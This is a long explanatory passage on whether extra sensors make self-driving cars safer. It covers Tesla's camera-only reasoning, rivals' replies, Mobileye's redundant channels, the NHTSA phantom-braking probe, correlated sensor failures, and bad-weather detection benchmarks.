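In 2021, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, asked, "When radar and vision disagree, which one do you believe?" He chose vision, saying it was much more precise. According to CleanTechnica's *Tesla’s Andrej Karpathy Gives A Keynote At CVPO 2021 Workshop*, Karpathy, then Tesla's senior director of AI, quoted the remark three weeks after Tesla began shipping cars without radar. Karpathy argued that once cameras are perhaps 100 times better than radar, the radar mostly adds noise.

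In theory, an extra sensor cannot make ideal software worse, because the software could give it a weight of zero. Tesla's argument that extra sensors can reduce safety is stronger for real software, which never knows the right weights exactly. A radar that cannot distinguish a stopped lorry from a gantry will often disagree with the camera, and on a clear day the camera will usually be right. The radar is useful only if the software sometimes follows it instead of the camera, but then the car will sometimes brake for gantries. In August 2025 Musk called this problem "sensor contention" and said that lidar and radar reduce safety (Electrek, 2025).

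The other half of the case concerns effort, as Templeton (2022) summarises in *Andrej Karpathy, former AI head at Tesla, explains taking out sensors*. Extra sensors cost money, need calibration, complicate the supply chain and add to the software. Driving requires vision anyway (Zhang and colleagues also call the camera irreplaceable), so if vision is also sufficient, work on other sensors takes effort away from it. Karpathy also considers a large data-gathering fleet more valuable than more sensors. Elluswamy says that Tesla's fleet can produce 500 years of driving data a day, from which the company picks out rare events. He argues that people drive with their eyes, so cameras already provide enough information, and the remaining problem is to extract it with AI.

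This reasoning is most convincing in good visibility. At a visibility of 50 m, a lorry 100 m away keeps only about 0.25% of its contrast, which leaves very little for any software to extract. A human driver has the same problem and is supposed to slow down. A camera-only car can also slow down, but it must first recognise how far it can see.

### The replies

Dmitri Dolgov, co-chief executive of the robotaxi company Waymo, accepts that human drivers show what eyes alone can do. In CleanTechnica's *Waymo CEO* (2026), he calls cameras a reasonable choice for driver assistance or for roughly matching human performance. For a car that is to be far safer than a person, he says, weak sensing makes the safety curve flatten "way too early", meaning that better software eventually stops making the car much safer. CleanTechnica quotes no figures for this curve. John Krafcik, a former Waymo chief executive,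 disputes the comparison with people. Electrek reported that he told an interviewer human vision is far more capable than a car's.

Jesse Levinson of Zoox, another robotaxi company, told Templeton that more sensors do bring more work and more noise, but that good fusion can find the true signal in contradictory data. Templeton adds that lidar already detects a large class of obstacles reliably, while nobody knows when cameras will.

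Musk wrote in August 2025 that Waymo's cars could not drive on highways because of sensor ambiguity. Briefly's *Elon Musk once said Waymo's robotaxis can't drive on highways* recounts that Waymo, whose fifth-generation system has 29 cameras, six radars and five lidars, then began driving on them. Sensor conflict is thus manageable at highway speed, which refutes one strong version of Tesla's claim, though it does not show that the extra sensors made the cars safer.

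Tesla's robotaxi service in Austin extended its closing time from 10 pm to 11 pm in October 2026, and Musk said the main remaining problem was avoiding pets that are hard to see at night, such as "grey kittens on grey tarmac". Lambert (2026), in *Musk explains why Tesla Robotaxi is not running at night*, argues that lidar is the answer because it needs neither ambient light nor contrast. Lidar does work in the dark, but it may not distinguish an animal as small as a kitten from debris. With the horizontal resolution of 0.1° to 0.2° given earlier, a lidar's points are 7 to 14 cm apart at a distance of 40 m, so a kitten 20 cm long would return only one to three points in each scan line.

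### Mobileye's separate channels

Makers of multi-sensor systems disagree about what the extra sensors are for. Dolgov says that Waymo's sensors are complementary, "not backups to each other", according to Slashdot's *Waymo CEO Explains Why Camera-Only Self-Driving Falls Short*. Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance and self-driving systems, wants them to be backups. Mobileye's *Autonomous-Vehicle Safety Demands True Redundancy* (2020) describes one channel with only cameras and another with only radar and lidar. Each must detect everything relevant and build its own model of the surroundings. Mobileye developed the channels on separate test fleets, so each had to drive without the other's sensors. In a production vehicle, the camera channel is primary and the radar-lidar channel is the backup.

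A major attraction of independent sensing channels is that they need less driving to validate. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), which sets out Mobileye's approach, estimates that validating a sensing system as a whole would take more than a billion hours of driving, equivalent to recording 3.3 million cars for a year. Mobileye's *True Redundancy* says that tens of thousands of hours per channel are enough. If each hour counts as one trial and the channels fail independently, their failure probabilities multiply, so two channels that each fail once in about 32,000 hours would fail together about once in a billion hours.

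Mobileye multiplies the channels' rates of missing an object. The result is the vehicle's miss rate only if the channels fail independently and either one can trigger braking on its own. Using different sensors makes independence more plausible but does not guarantee it. Letting either channel trigger braking also nearly doubles false alarms, as the table shows.

A third system can keep both errors low, but a majority vote works only for yes-or-no decisions. If three systems propose three different paths, there may be no majority. Mobileye therefore proposes a "primary", a "guardian" and a "fallback". The primary proposes a path and the guardian checks it. If the guardian rejects it, the vehicle follows the fallback's path. An error gets through only if at least two of the three are wrong, so independent error rates of 1% again give about 0.03%. For a decision about braking, the scheme is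 the same as a two-out-of-three vote.

Separate channels also have the drawback that they do not combine weak evidence. In the earlier example of two faint clues, each channel would reach only 40% and neither would brake, whereas a fused system would reach 80%. Amnon Shashua, Mobileye's chief executive, counters that a vehicle with separate channels can keep driving safely if one fails, while one with low-level fusion must stop at once. His argument is strong when a camera breaks, but in thick fog the backup channel's lidar is degraded too, and the vehicle may depend on radar alone.

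### Unexpected braking in 695,000 Teslas

An investigation by the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) gives some idea of the consequences of false braking on the road. It covered about 695,000 Tesla Model 3 and Model Y cars from the 2021 and 2022 model years. Drivers complained of sudden braking while cruise control or a more advanced driver-assistance function was on. NHTSA opened the investigation in February 2022 and announced its closure on 2 July 2026, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026).

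NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026), the closing document, counts 1,182 complaints to the agency and about 25,900 reports in all, most of them from Tesla. Typically, a car at highway speed slowed by 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds with no vehicle ahead in its lane, often in sunshine with shadows on the road. NHTSA found no collisions or injuries. Drivers usually pressed the accelerator to override the braking, and NHTSA judged that the gap to the car behind did not shrink enough to cause a collision.

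A rough calculation makes the absence of crashes plausible. Suppose a car at 70 mph slows by 15 mph over two seconds and then holds its speed. A driver following one second behind, or about 31 m, has nearly six seconds to react before hitting it. A driver only 10 m behind has about two and a half. A Level 4 vehicle might have nobody to press the accelerator, so the same false detection could last longer and have worse consequences.

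Tesla released software updates aimed at the problem in February and March 2022. Reports fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in 2026 before the investigation closed. The decline is consistent with the updates having worked without added sensors. But complaint counts are a poor measure of how often cars brake unnecessarily, and NHTSA notes that complaints rose around a recall, the opening of the investigation and media coverage. The document also has no information on whether the updates made the cars slower to react to real obstacles, a possible side effect of suppressing false alarms. NHTSA examined Tesla crashes in poor visibility in a separate investigation.

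The case does not show whether radar would have helped. NHTSA observed that some of the behaviour in Tesla's data "aligned with" the change from combined radar and cameras to cameras alone in mid-2021. But the document includes no comparison of matched groups of cars with and without radar, and changing the sensors also means changing the software. NHTSA closed the case because the demonstrated hazard was low, but stated that closing it was not a finding that no safety defect exists.

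## How often different sensors fail together

The previous section's calculations for voting and separate channels assumed that the channels fail independently, but two sensors in the same fog do not. The remaining protection depends on the error correlation ρ, which measures how strongly the errors of two channels occur together. It is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the channels always fail at the same time.

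### The cost of a small correlation

Suppose each of two channels misses an obstacle with probability p, and both miss it with probability P. Independence would make P equal to p². If the channels always missed the same obstacles, P would equal p. The correlation expresses how far P has moved from the first value towards the second:

ρ = (P − p²) / (p − p²)

Solving for P gives p² + ρp(1 − p). For a good sensor, 1 − p is almost exactly 1, so

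P ≈ ρp + p²

Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021) use this formula in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, a study of whether redundant channels make automated vehicles easier to test. If p is 1 in 10,000 and ρ is 0.01, then p² is 1 in 100 million but ρp is 1 in a million, so the pair fails about 100 times as often as it would if the failures were independent.

*Bayesian Test Design for Reliability Assessments of Safety-Relevant Environment Sensors* (Berk, Kroll and colleagues, 2017) gives a more intuitive reading of ρ. When errors are rare, ρ is roughly the chance that one sensor errs given that the other has. With a correlation of 0.01, the second sensor misses about one in 100 of the obstacles that the first one misses. If the sensors erred independently, it would miss only one in 10,000 of them.

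The second sensor is still well worth having in this example because it cuts misses from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in a million. But the correlation limits the benefit to a factor of 1/ρ, or 100, and better sensors do not raise that limit. If engineers made both sensors ten times as reliable, the pair would fail about ten times less often, whereas it would fail 100 times less often if the failures were independent.

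A correlation of 0.01 considerably changes two examples from the previous section. Mobileye's two channels, each failing once in about 32,000 hours, would fail together once in about 3 million hours instead of once in a billion. In Werling and colleagues' example of a vehicle partly blocking the lane, the maximum miss rate for each channel would fall from about one in 2,450 to about one in 60,000.

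Much smaller correlations can matter when errors are very rare. Berk and colleagues calculate the error rate of three identical sensors under a majority vote, where each sensor makes one safety-relevant error in 10 million hours. If the errors were independent, the system's error rate would be about 4 × 10⁻¹⁹ per hour. A correlation of 0.00001 raises it to about 3 × 10⁻¹², some 7 million times as high. The increase is so large because 0.00001 is far larger than the chance of an error in any one measurement, which is about 1.4 in a trillion at 20 measurements a second. Even with this correlation, the three sensors together would err about 30,000 times less often than one alone.

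In the main model, the beta-binomial, the chance of an error varies from one measurement to the next, and all the sensors share that variation. In bad conditions the chance is high for every sensor at once, and the more the chance varies, the more strongly the sensors' errors are correlated. A version with two conditions, fog and clear air, is simple enough to work out by hand.

### How fog alone creates correlation

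The numbers in this example are illustrative. Fog occurs 1% of the time. In fog, a camera misses 50% of objects and a lidar misses 40%. Without fog, each misses 0.1%. Within each condition, their errors are independent, so in fog the lidar has a 40% chance of missing an object whether or not the camera misses it.

| | In fog (1% of the time) | Otherwise (99%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera misses | 50% | 0.1% | 0.60% |
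| Lidar misses | 40% | 0.1% | 0.50% |
| Both miss | 20% | 0.0001% | 0.20% |
| Camera, lidar and radar all miss | 1% | 0.000005% | 0.01% |

Multiplying the two average miss rates suggests that the sensors would both miss 0.003% of objects. The true figure is 0.2%, about 67 times as high, and almost all of these joint misses happen in fog. The overall correlation between the sensors' misses is about 0.36, and it comes entirely from the changing weather, since the correlation is zero within the fog and zero outside it.

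The last row adds a radar that misses 5% of objects in all weather. On average it misses eight times as many objects as the camera, yet it reduces the joint miss rate twentyfold, to about 0.01%, because its errors do not depend on the fog. A second lidar would miss only 0.5% of objects on average, but it would leave the joint rate at 0.08%, even on the generous assumption that the two lidars miss different objects in the fog. When engineers choose an additional sensor, its miss rate in conditions where the other sensors fail therefore matters more than its average miss rate.

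The vehicle gets this benefit only if each sensor can trigger the brakes on its own. If two of the three sensors had to agree, the vehicle would miss about 0.23% of objects, slightly more than it would with only a camera and lidar, either of which could trigger the brakes.

The same numbers allow a rough comparison between radar and condition-measuring hardware. If an instrument detected all fog and the vehicle stopped safely each time, the camera and lidar would both miss only about 0.0001% of objects, even without radar. If the instrument missed 5% of the fog, the rate would be about 0.01%, the same as with the radar. In this example, the instrument is better than the radar only if it detects more than about 95% of the fog and the vehicle can always stop safely.

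### Neural networks that make the same mistakes

Sensors can fail together because of a shared cause outside the vehicle, such as fog, or because the neural networks that interpret their data share weaknesses, even when engineers train the networks separately. Gottschalk and colleagues measured this in pairs of small networks trained on simple image tasks, either recognising handwritten letters or sorting small colour photographs of animals and machines into ten classes. They varied whether the two networks in a pair shared training images, architecture and the method of setting initial values, and ran every combination ten times.

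Networks trained on the same images had error correlations of about 0.71 for the letters and 0.74 for the photographs. Training them on separate images lowered the correlations to about 0.58 and 0.65, while changing the architecture or starting point made almost no difference. For the letters, a correlation of 0.58 means that when one network misread a letter, the other misread it about 62% of the time, compared with about 10% if their errors had been independent. These results suggest that BMW's use of separate training datasets for its three channels helps, but that most of the correlation can remain when the networks receive the same kind of image.

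The correlation was highest where the networks were most confident. Gottschalk and colleagues sorted the test images into eight equal groups by the networks' combined uncertainty. For networks trained on separate data, the correlation was about 0.25 in the most uncertain group and close to 1 in the most certain one. Mislabelled test images may explain part of this, since two good networks would both answer correctly and both be marked wrong. Even so, agreement between two confident networks is weaker evidence that they are right than it would be if they failed independently.

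The researchers trained the networks with a penalty for making the same mistakes. A strong penalty reduced the correlation on the letters to below 0.3, but the networks' average accuracy fell from over 91% to about 72%. A mild penalty gave the best combined result, an improvement of almost one percentage point, with a correlation of around 0.5.

Giving the networks different data worked better. To imitate several sensors, Gottschalk and colleagues took three-dimensional versions of handwritten digits and gave each of five networks a flat view from a different angle. The average correlation fell to about 0.25. Each network was wrong on 18% to 30% of the digits, and all five were wrong on about 3%. If their errors had been independent, all five would have been wrong on only about 0.1%. Still, all five were wrong together about an eighth as often as a typical single network was wrong. In the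 letter task, where five networks received the same image, each was wrong about 9% of the time and all five about 4%, only a twofold reduction. The tasks differ, so the comparison is rough, but it favours different sensors over different software for the same sensor.

Gottschalk and colleagues warn that their findings do not apply directly to cameras, lidars and radars, which differ physically far more than five views of the same digit. That difference could make the real correlation lower than 0.25, although bad weather, which the digit experiment did not include, could make it higher. The networks also made errors far more often than is acceptable in a driving system, and a correlation measured at an error rate of 25% may not hold at a rate of 1 in 10,000.

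### Why a low correlation is hard to prove

Separate perception channels reduce the amount of test data needed, but they save less when they are more correlated. Gottschalk and colleagues estimate that directly proving that a system's perception is much safer than a human driver's would take at least 1.5 trillion labelled images. Labelling them would cost about €1.16 trillion, a third of Germany's economic output in 2019. Two fully independent channels would reduce the number of images to about 52 million, while two channels with a correlation of 0.01 would need about 37 billion.

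Berk and colleagues find a similar pattern in the hours of test driving needed. To show with 95% probability that a single sensor makes no more than one safety-relevant error in 10 million hours, engineers would have to drive it for 19.2 million hours without such an error. A system that takes a majority vote of three independent sensors could meet the same target after only 40 hours of testing each sensor. A correlation of 0.0001 between the sensors' errors would raise that to about 5,900 hours, which is still feasible.

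Engineers can realize these savings only if they can show that the correlation is low. Suppose a pair of channels may jointly miss no more than 1 in 100 million obstacles. Testing the pair directly takes about 300 million obstacles without a joint miss, for 95% confidence. If the channels are independent, each may miss 1 in 10,000, which takes about 37,000 obstacles to test. But this calculation holds only if ρ is no larger than about 0.0001, meaning that the second channel is hardly more likely to miss an obstacle the first has missed than an obstacle in general. Showing this takes about 30,000 misses by the first channel. At one miss per 10,000 obstacles, that requires 300 million obstacles, as many as the direct test.

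Gottschalk and colleagues reach the same conclusion statistically. The uncertainty in a measured correlation shrinks only with the square root of the number of observations, so even if the true correlation is zero, showing that it is below 0.0001 takes about 270 million paired observations.

Correlation from a known cause is much easier to measure. In the fog example, engineers need only the miss rates in fog and in clear air and how often fog occurs. A few hundred objects in a fog chamber would give a usable estimate of miss rates near 50%. Werling and colleagues likewise propose splitting the data by identifiable cause and estimating the failure rates separately in each part. They stage rare scenarios on a test track because a development fleet encounters them too rarely. A staged test can reveal correlation from unidentified causes only by luck. General models of dependent failure exist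 for such correlation, but Werling and colleagues note that the models' parameters are difficult to estimate from so few failures.

### Estimating error rates without knowing the truth

Counting a sensor's errors normally requires a record of what was on the road, made by better reference sensors or by people labelling the data. In *Absicherung der Umfeldwahrnehmung von hoch- und vollautomatisierten Fahrzeugen*, a German conference paper on validating automated vehicles' perception, Berk, Schubert and colleagues (2018) describe a way to do without this record. They use the agreements and disagreements between sensors, which a fleet of ordinary cars could log.

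At each moment, each sensor reports either an object or nothing in a given area, so three sensors can produce eight patterns of reports. How often each pattern occurs depends on how often an object is present, how often each sensor detects real objects, and how often each reports false ones. Software can therefore search for the rates that best explain the observed pattern frequencies.

Three sensors can produce eight combinations of detections and non-detections. The frequencies of these combinations must add up to 100%, so only seven of them are independent. Even if the sensors' errors are independent, there are seven unknowns to estimate: a detection rate and a false-alarm rate for each sensor, plus the frequency of objects. A correlation between errors would be an eighth, so engineers have to assume something about it or bring in other information.

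Suppose the camera and lidar both miss a lorry in fog and the radar reports it. A model that wrongly assumes independent errors will tend to count the radar's correct report as a false alarm, because a double miss would be very unlikely if errors were independent. Berk and colleagues state that the method finds the correct error rates only if the model of dependence is adequate. They illustrate this with a numerical experiment in which they knew the true rates.

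The 2018 paper argues that the errors of real radars, cameras and lidars should be only weakly dependent, because the sensors work on different physical principles, but it gives no measurement and leaves the question to future research. None of the correlations in this section describes the errors of a real camera, lidar and radar on the same car. Those of Gottschalk and colleagues come from image tasks, those in the 2017 paper are assumed values, and the 0.36 for fog is calculated from invented miss rates.

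### Causes that several sensors share

Even without a measured correlation, engineers can look for conditions and faults that affect several sensors at once. Werling and colleagues give stationary objects as an example. Lidar and radar software sometimes has difficulty separating a stationary object from its background, so both sensors may miss a stopped vehicle, even in clear weather.

This weakens the case for radar in the fog example, where the radar missed 5% of objects regardless of what they were. If it missed half of all stopped lorries, adding it would halve the share of them missed by all three sensors, to about 0.1%, instead of cutting it twentyfold, to 0.01%. Werling and colleagues therefore estimate each channel's performance separately for the scenario in question, such as a stationary vehicle partly blocking the lane.

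A condition that affects several sensors at once can also affect braking. Rain shortens the distance at which sensors detect an obstacle and lengthens the distance the car needs to stop, so late detections tend to coincide with long stops. A risk model that treats detection distance and stopping distance as unrelated could underestimate the number of collisions, even if it handles the correlation between sensors carefully.

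Some causes have a clear effect only in combination, and tests that vary one factor at a time can miss them. Werling and colleagues show this with simulated data on how four factors affect a sensor's detection distance. In 100 experiments that varied one factor at a time, the angle of the other vehicle appeared to have no significant effect. In 96 experiments covering all 16 combinations of high and low values, the angle did matter, and its effect depended on the speed of the approaching car. They also recommend keeping a weak factor in the analysis if it affects several channels, because a small effect on each can still make them fail together.

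Faults inside the vehicle also cause shared errors. Besides weather and dirt, Possenti and colleagues list hardware, calibration and software faults, and combinations of these. Vibration can shift sensors relative to one another, and temperature changes can make the calibration of lidars and radars drift. Delays or faulty time stamps can make the system treat data from different moments as simultaneous.

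Calibration and timing errors can make the combined system fail even when every sensor has detected the obstacle. A radar misaligned by one degree places a lorry 100 m away about 1.7 m to the side, roughly half a lane. If two sensors' clocks differ by a tenth of a second, a car travelling at 130 km/h moves 3.6 m between measurements that the software treats as simultaneous. Software that accepts an object only when two sensors report it in the same place may then reject a lorry that both have detected. Adding a third sensor helps only if it is correctly calibrated and synchronised.

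Software inside the sensors can also fail. Possenti and colleagues list crashed drivers, lost data and frames in the wrong order, which can affect any of the three sensor types. A single crash could disable all of them if they share something, such as a computer, a clock or a piece of code. Werling and colleagues say that technical measures can often keep hardware and software faults from spreading between channels. For perception limitations, however, they say that using sensors that work on different principles can reduce the influence of a shared cause but not entirely eliminate it. They also check the tools used to train and evaluate the channels, since a faulty tool could introduce the same error into all three.

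A fault and a triggering condition can also coincide. Possenti and colleagues describe one such combination, in which a camera and a lidar have shifted out of alignment and the vehicle then enters fog. The fog weakens both sensors' data, and the misalignment prevents the software from matching what remains. ISO 26262 covers the misalignment and ISO 21448 covers the fog, so separate teams applying the two standards could each judge their own part tolerable and overlook the combination.

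Possenti and colleagues have published 94 software routines that add faults to recorded camera, lidar and radar data at four levels of severity. Engineers can use them to test how a fusion system behaves when two sensors degrade together. The routines don't show how often this happens on the road, because they produce faults on demand, and the accompanying list gives the sensor types each fault can affect but not how often the fault occurs.

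## Measured gains from combining sensors in bad weather

To study how much a second sensor helps a real car in fog or snow, researchers have driven one car with several sensors through bad weather. They then ran detection software on the recordings from each sensor alone and from several together. The correlations in the previous section cannot be used to measure this benefit because they came from assumed values and image tasks.

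### Trained in clear weather, tested in fog

Bijelic, Gruber and colleagues built the first large multi-sensor dataset of driving in bad weather for *Seeing Through Fog Without Seeing Fog* (2019). Their test car covered 10,000 km in Germany, Sweden, Denmark and Finland with a stereo camera, two lidars, a 77 GHz radar, a gated camera and a thermal camera. They labelled about 5,500 frames in clear weather, 1,000 in light fog, 1,000 in dense fog (visibility below 100 m, as judged by the labellers) and 4,000 in snow or rain. Because bad weather was scarce, they trained their software only on clear weather and kept the rest for testing.

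They scored each detector by average precision (AP), the usual measure in this field. A detector draws boxes around the objects it finds and gives each box a confidence value. A box counts as correct if it overlaps the true box enough. Overlap is the area or volume the two boxes share, divided by the total they cover together. If the software accepts boxes with lower confidence, it finds more objects but also makes more false detections. AP averages the share of correct boxes over the whole range of confidence thresholds. A score of 100 means that the detector found every object without a false detection.

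The table gives the AP for cars of moderate difficulty. The combined detectors use the ordinary camera, gated camera, lidar and radar.

| Detector | Clear | Light fog | Dense fog | Snow or rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera alone | 75.8 | 78.5 | 78.3 | 74.4 |
| Gated camera alone | 62.0 | 69.6 | 66.8 | 61.3 |
| Lidar alone | 57.3 | 54.8 | 25.2 | 52.3 |
| Radar alone | 8.5 | 13.2 | 13.6 | 11.0 |
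| Combined at the start | 76.6 | 78.2 | 69.2 | 73.7 |
| Combined at the end | 78.0 | 78.7 | 68.5 | 75.3 |
| Combined with adaptive weights | 85.6 | 88.0 | 81.5 | 83.7 |

In dense fog, the two simpler ways of combining the sensors scored nine to ten points below the camera alone. Both were trained in clear weather, where the lidar and camera agree, but in fog the two sensors no longer did. The adaptive version estimates how much detail each small patch of each sensor's data contains and gives more weight to the more detailed patches. It beat the camera in every condition, but its lead was smallest in dense fog, the kind of weather that is supposed to justify the extra sensors. It led by three points there, compared with ten in clear weather. For the easiest cars in dense fog, it scored 87.7 and the camera 87.9.

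Comparisons down a column are safer than comparisons along a row. The camera scored higher in dense fog than in clear air, but it did not see better there. Bijelic and colleagues point out that traffic may thin out in bad weather, so that fewer cars hide behind others. The radar's very low scores also need careful interpretation. It reported at most 100 targets and did not measure height, so the software stretched each echo over the full height of the image. A detector can hardly draw a tight box from such data, even around a car that the radar has clearly registered.

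### Lidar and imaging radar on K-Radar

Newer "4D" radars also measure height. For *K-Radar*, Paek, Kong and Wijaya (2022) mounted one on a car with two lidars and four stereo cameras and recorded 58 sequences, about 35,000 frames, on Korean roads in weather ranging from clear to heavy snow. After five minutes of driving in heavy snow, a thick layer covered the front camera, the lidar and the radar, and sleet froze on the front of the lidar. The dataset therefore captures the effects of blocked sensors as well as those of particles in the air.

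*Availability-aware Sensor Fusion via Unified Canonical Space* (Paek and Kong, 2025) tests a single trained network on every combination of the three sensors. The scores below are for detecting sedans, where a detection counts as correct if its three-dimensional box has at least 30% overlap with the labeled box.

| Sensors | All weather | Clear (19 sequences) | Fog (6) | Rain (8) | Sleet (12) | Heavy snow (7) |
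|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | 14.8 | 14.9 | – | – | – | – |
| Radar | 47.3 | 40.7 | 84.4 | 41.0 | 45.9 | 56.5 |
| Lidar | 73.0 | 73.0 | 92.9 | 64.3 | 64.9 | 54.5 |
| Camera and radar | 52.7 | 49.1 | 84.6 | 44.6 | 46.0 | 57.2 |
| Camera and lidar | 76.4 | 78.3 | 93.4 | 69.4 | 64.2 | 57.1 |
| Lidar and radar | 77.3 | 77.7 | 95.5 | 71.0 | 74.4 | 65.4 |
| All three | 79.3 | 78.8 | 93.7 | 72.9 | 74.2 | 65.8 |

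Adding radar to lidar improved performance by 4.7 points in clear weather, 9.5 in sleet and 10.9 in heavy snow, where the lidar performed worst. Sensor diversity is supposed to help most when one sensor performs badly, and it did here, whereas the 2019 result in dense fog showed the opposite. All three sensors together still performed worst in heavy snow.

The camera added almost nothing in snow, but this is weak evidence against cameras. Paek and Kong trained the camera part only on clear and overcast scenes and used a single forward image, from which distance is hard to judge. K-Radar's scoring also requires 3D boxes, which suits a lidar, whereas Bijelic's team placed all the data in the camera's view, which suits a camera. These differences probably explain much of why the camera was the best single sensor in one study and the worst in the other.

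Lidar alone scored 20 points higher in fog than in clear weather, which makes fog look like the easiest condition in the table. Fog itself can't have improved the lidar's performance, so the most likely explanation is thin fog, simple scenes or both. All six fog sequences show daytime scenes on mountain roads or at the roadside. The dataset defines fog as weather in which distant objects are only dimly visible, and nobody measured the visibility. The gain of 2.6 points from adding radar therefore doesn't show how much radar would help in fog with a visibility of 50 m.

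The average for all weather can also hide a very bad result for an important kind of obstacle. For buses and trucks, the three sensors together scored 60.4 overall and 68.9 in heavy snow, but only 8.0 in rain. The rain sequences may contain few such vehicles, in which case a handful of misses could explain the low score.

### Same sensors, different software

Whether radar or lidar performs better in snow depends on the network that interprets the data. In the original tests by Paek and colleagues, radar scored 44.5 in heavy snow and lidar scored 29.7. When Paek and Kong used a different lidar network and evaluated only a narrow corridor ahead of the car, lidar scored 52.9 and radar scored 43.1.

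Software makes an even larger difference to combined systems. On the same corridor, with a stricter overlap requirement of 50%, a lidar-only network scored 24.6 in heavy snow. L4DR, an earlier network that combines lidar and radar, scored 37.0. Paek and Kong's network scored 66.7 with the same two types of sensor. Changing the software gained about 30 points, more than twice the 12.4-point difference between the lidar-only network and L4DR.

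These networks were all trained on data that included snow. *Open-Weather Robust 3D Detection via Dual-Critic Diffusion Alignment* (Li, Geng and colleagues, 2026) trained networks on clear weather, rain and sleet, then tested them on other weather types. L4DR scored 31.7 in heavy snow, for boxes seen from above. *RAF* (Park, Jeong and Yoon, 2026) reports 53.8 for the same network when training included heavy snow. The two set-ups do not match exactly, since L4DR's clear-weather score was also 8.5 points lower in the first, but the gap in heavy snow was 22 points. With heavy snow still left out of training, a method that uses the radar data to repair the lidar data raised the score only to 35.9. It helped more in fog, also left out of training, where the score rose from 81.3 to 88.8. Adding radar therefore does not remove the need to train on the weather in which the car will drive.

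Simulation lets researchers set the fog density. Panwar and colleagues found that adding radar improved a camera-lidar detector in simulated scenes with visibilities of 165, 100 and 50 m. However, they did not simulate the effect of fog on the radar. This is close to correct for the signal's path through the air, but it also means the network always has one undisturbed sensor, whereas ice on the cover could disturb a real radar.

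### When one sensor fails

A combined system degrades gently if it loses some accuracy when a sensor fails but still does at least as well as the remaining sensors would alone. Paek and Kong's network does this on K-Radar. Its overall score fell from 79.3 to 77.6 with a damaged camera and to 58.9 with a damaged lidar. The lidar drop is large, but the score is still above the 52.7 that the network achieves with only camera and radar data. Its training covered all seven possible combinations of sensors.

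*MambaFusion* (2026) describes a camera-lidar network trained partly with sensors missing. It kept 85.2% of its mean average precision without any cameras and 67.3% without lidar. In *MSC-Bench* (2025), a comparison of six camera-lidar networks, failures such as a dead camera or incomplete lidar echoes had little effect individually, but performance fell substantially when a camera failure and incomplete echoes occurred together. Misalignment between the sensors was also among the most damaging conditions. Tests that remove one sensor at a time therefore poorly represent fog, which weakens camera and lidar together.

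Other systems perform worse when they use a failed sensor than when they leave it out. Park and colleagues sorted the K-Radar sequences by how well the front camera could see. The image was clear in 21 sequences, was partly blocked by snow, rain or fog in 28, and showed no objects in nine. They added the camera to two existing lidar-radar networks, L4DR and 3D-LRF, and scored the predicted boxes as seen from above.

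| Network | Clear image | Partly blocked | Fully blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| L4DR, lidar and radar only | 77.0 | 78.4 | 59.0 |
| L4DR, camera added | 81.5 | 77.5 | 55.6 |
| L4DR, camera weighted by reliability | 80.4 | 82.1 | 59.0 |
| 3D-LRF, lidar and radar only | 68.8 | 73.0 | 38.8 |
| 3D-LRF, camera added | 69.8 | 68.8 | 25.4 |
| 3D-LRF, camera weighted by reliability | 72.2 | 74.5 | 38.4 |

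When the image was fully blocked, adding the camera lowered L4DR's score by 3.4 points and 3D-LRF's by a third. The lidar and radar data were unchanged, so the blocked image caused the drops. This supports Tesla's claim that an extra sensor can make a real system worse.

Park and colleagues' method estimates the reliability of each part of the image and suppresses the unreliable parts. It recovered nearly all of the loss and made the partly blocked camera beneficial. Training the estimate required images labelled as clear, partly blocked or fully blocked. When the network learned its own reliability map without these labels, L4DR's overall score fell from 78.6 to 76.4. Good weighting therefore requires labelled training images that include the kinds of blockage that occur on the road.

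The problem also occurs outside K-Radar. *SB-BEVFusion* (2026) reports that common camera-lidar designs perform substantially worse when either input is missing, corrupted or noisy. *Perception Beyond the Visible* (2026) found the same problem in a task where software assigns every lidar point to an object or surface. Sensor failures and calibration drift lowered leading methods' scores by about 5 to 16 points, and a system with a corrupted second sensor could perform worse than one with a single good sensor. Adding a reliability estimate limited the loss from sensor failures to 1.2 points.

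### Why average precision is not a hazard rate

AP combines missed objects, false detections and badly placed boxes, so the score of 65.8 in heavy snow does not mean that the network missed 34% of the cars. The score also depends heavily on how much the test requires a predicted box to overlap the true one. When Paek and Kong raised the required overlap from 30% to 50%, the overall score with all three sensors fell from 79.3 to 52.9. If the software places a box of the right size 1.6 m too far along a 4.5 m car, the overlap is 48%. The box fails the stricter test and counts as both a miss and a false detection, even though a vehicle that braked for it would probably still stop in time.

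AP also gives every object equal weight, so a parked car 70 m away in another lane counts as much as a stopped lorry 30 m ahead. On K-Radar, the scored area ends at 72 m. Under the stopping formula and dry-road assumptions used earlier, a vehicle can stop within that distance from up to about 74 km/h. From 130 km/h it needs about 182 m, so these scores provide no evidence about stopping from motorway speed. The main results also cover only vehicles, although the dataset includes some labelled pedestrians and cyclists.

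The order of a detector's errors also matters, but AP doesn't capture it because it treats frames separately. Suppose two detectors each miss a stopped lorry in 20% of frames, at ten frames a second. The first misses frames at random, so it has a 0.03% chance of missing any given five frames in a row, or half a second of driving. The second detects the lorry in every frame of four approaches and in no frame of the fifth. The two could have the same AP, but a car using the first would almost always brake in time, while a car using the second would hit the lorry in one approach out of five.

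AP also does not include processing time. On the graphics card that Park and colleagues used, adding the camera and its reliability estimate slowed L4DR from 5.4 to 4.2 frames a second. At 130 km/h, a vehicle would travel 8.6 m between results instead of 6.7 m. Faster hardware would shrink this difference, but the higher AP alone does not show whether the vehicle would detect the obstacle sooner.

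Volk, Gamerdinger and colleagues (2020), in *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems*, propose a score that addresses several of these problems. It requires more accurate bounding boxes for closer objects and accounts for detection time. The calculation also predicts the paths of the vehicle and other road users over slightly more than the time needed to brake, using a braking rate that depends on the weather. An undetected object that comes within the safe distance multiplies the score by 0.9 if a collision would have almost no effect, 0.75 for a risk of minor injury, 0.5 for a risk of serious injury and 0 if death is likely.

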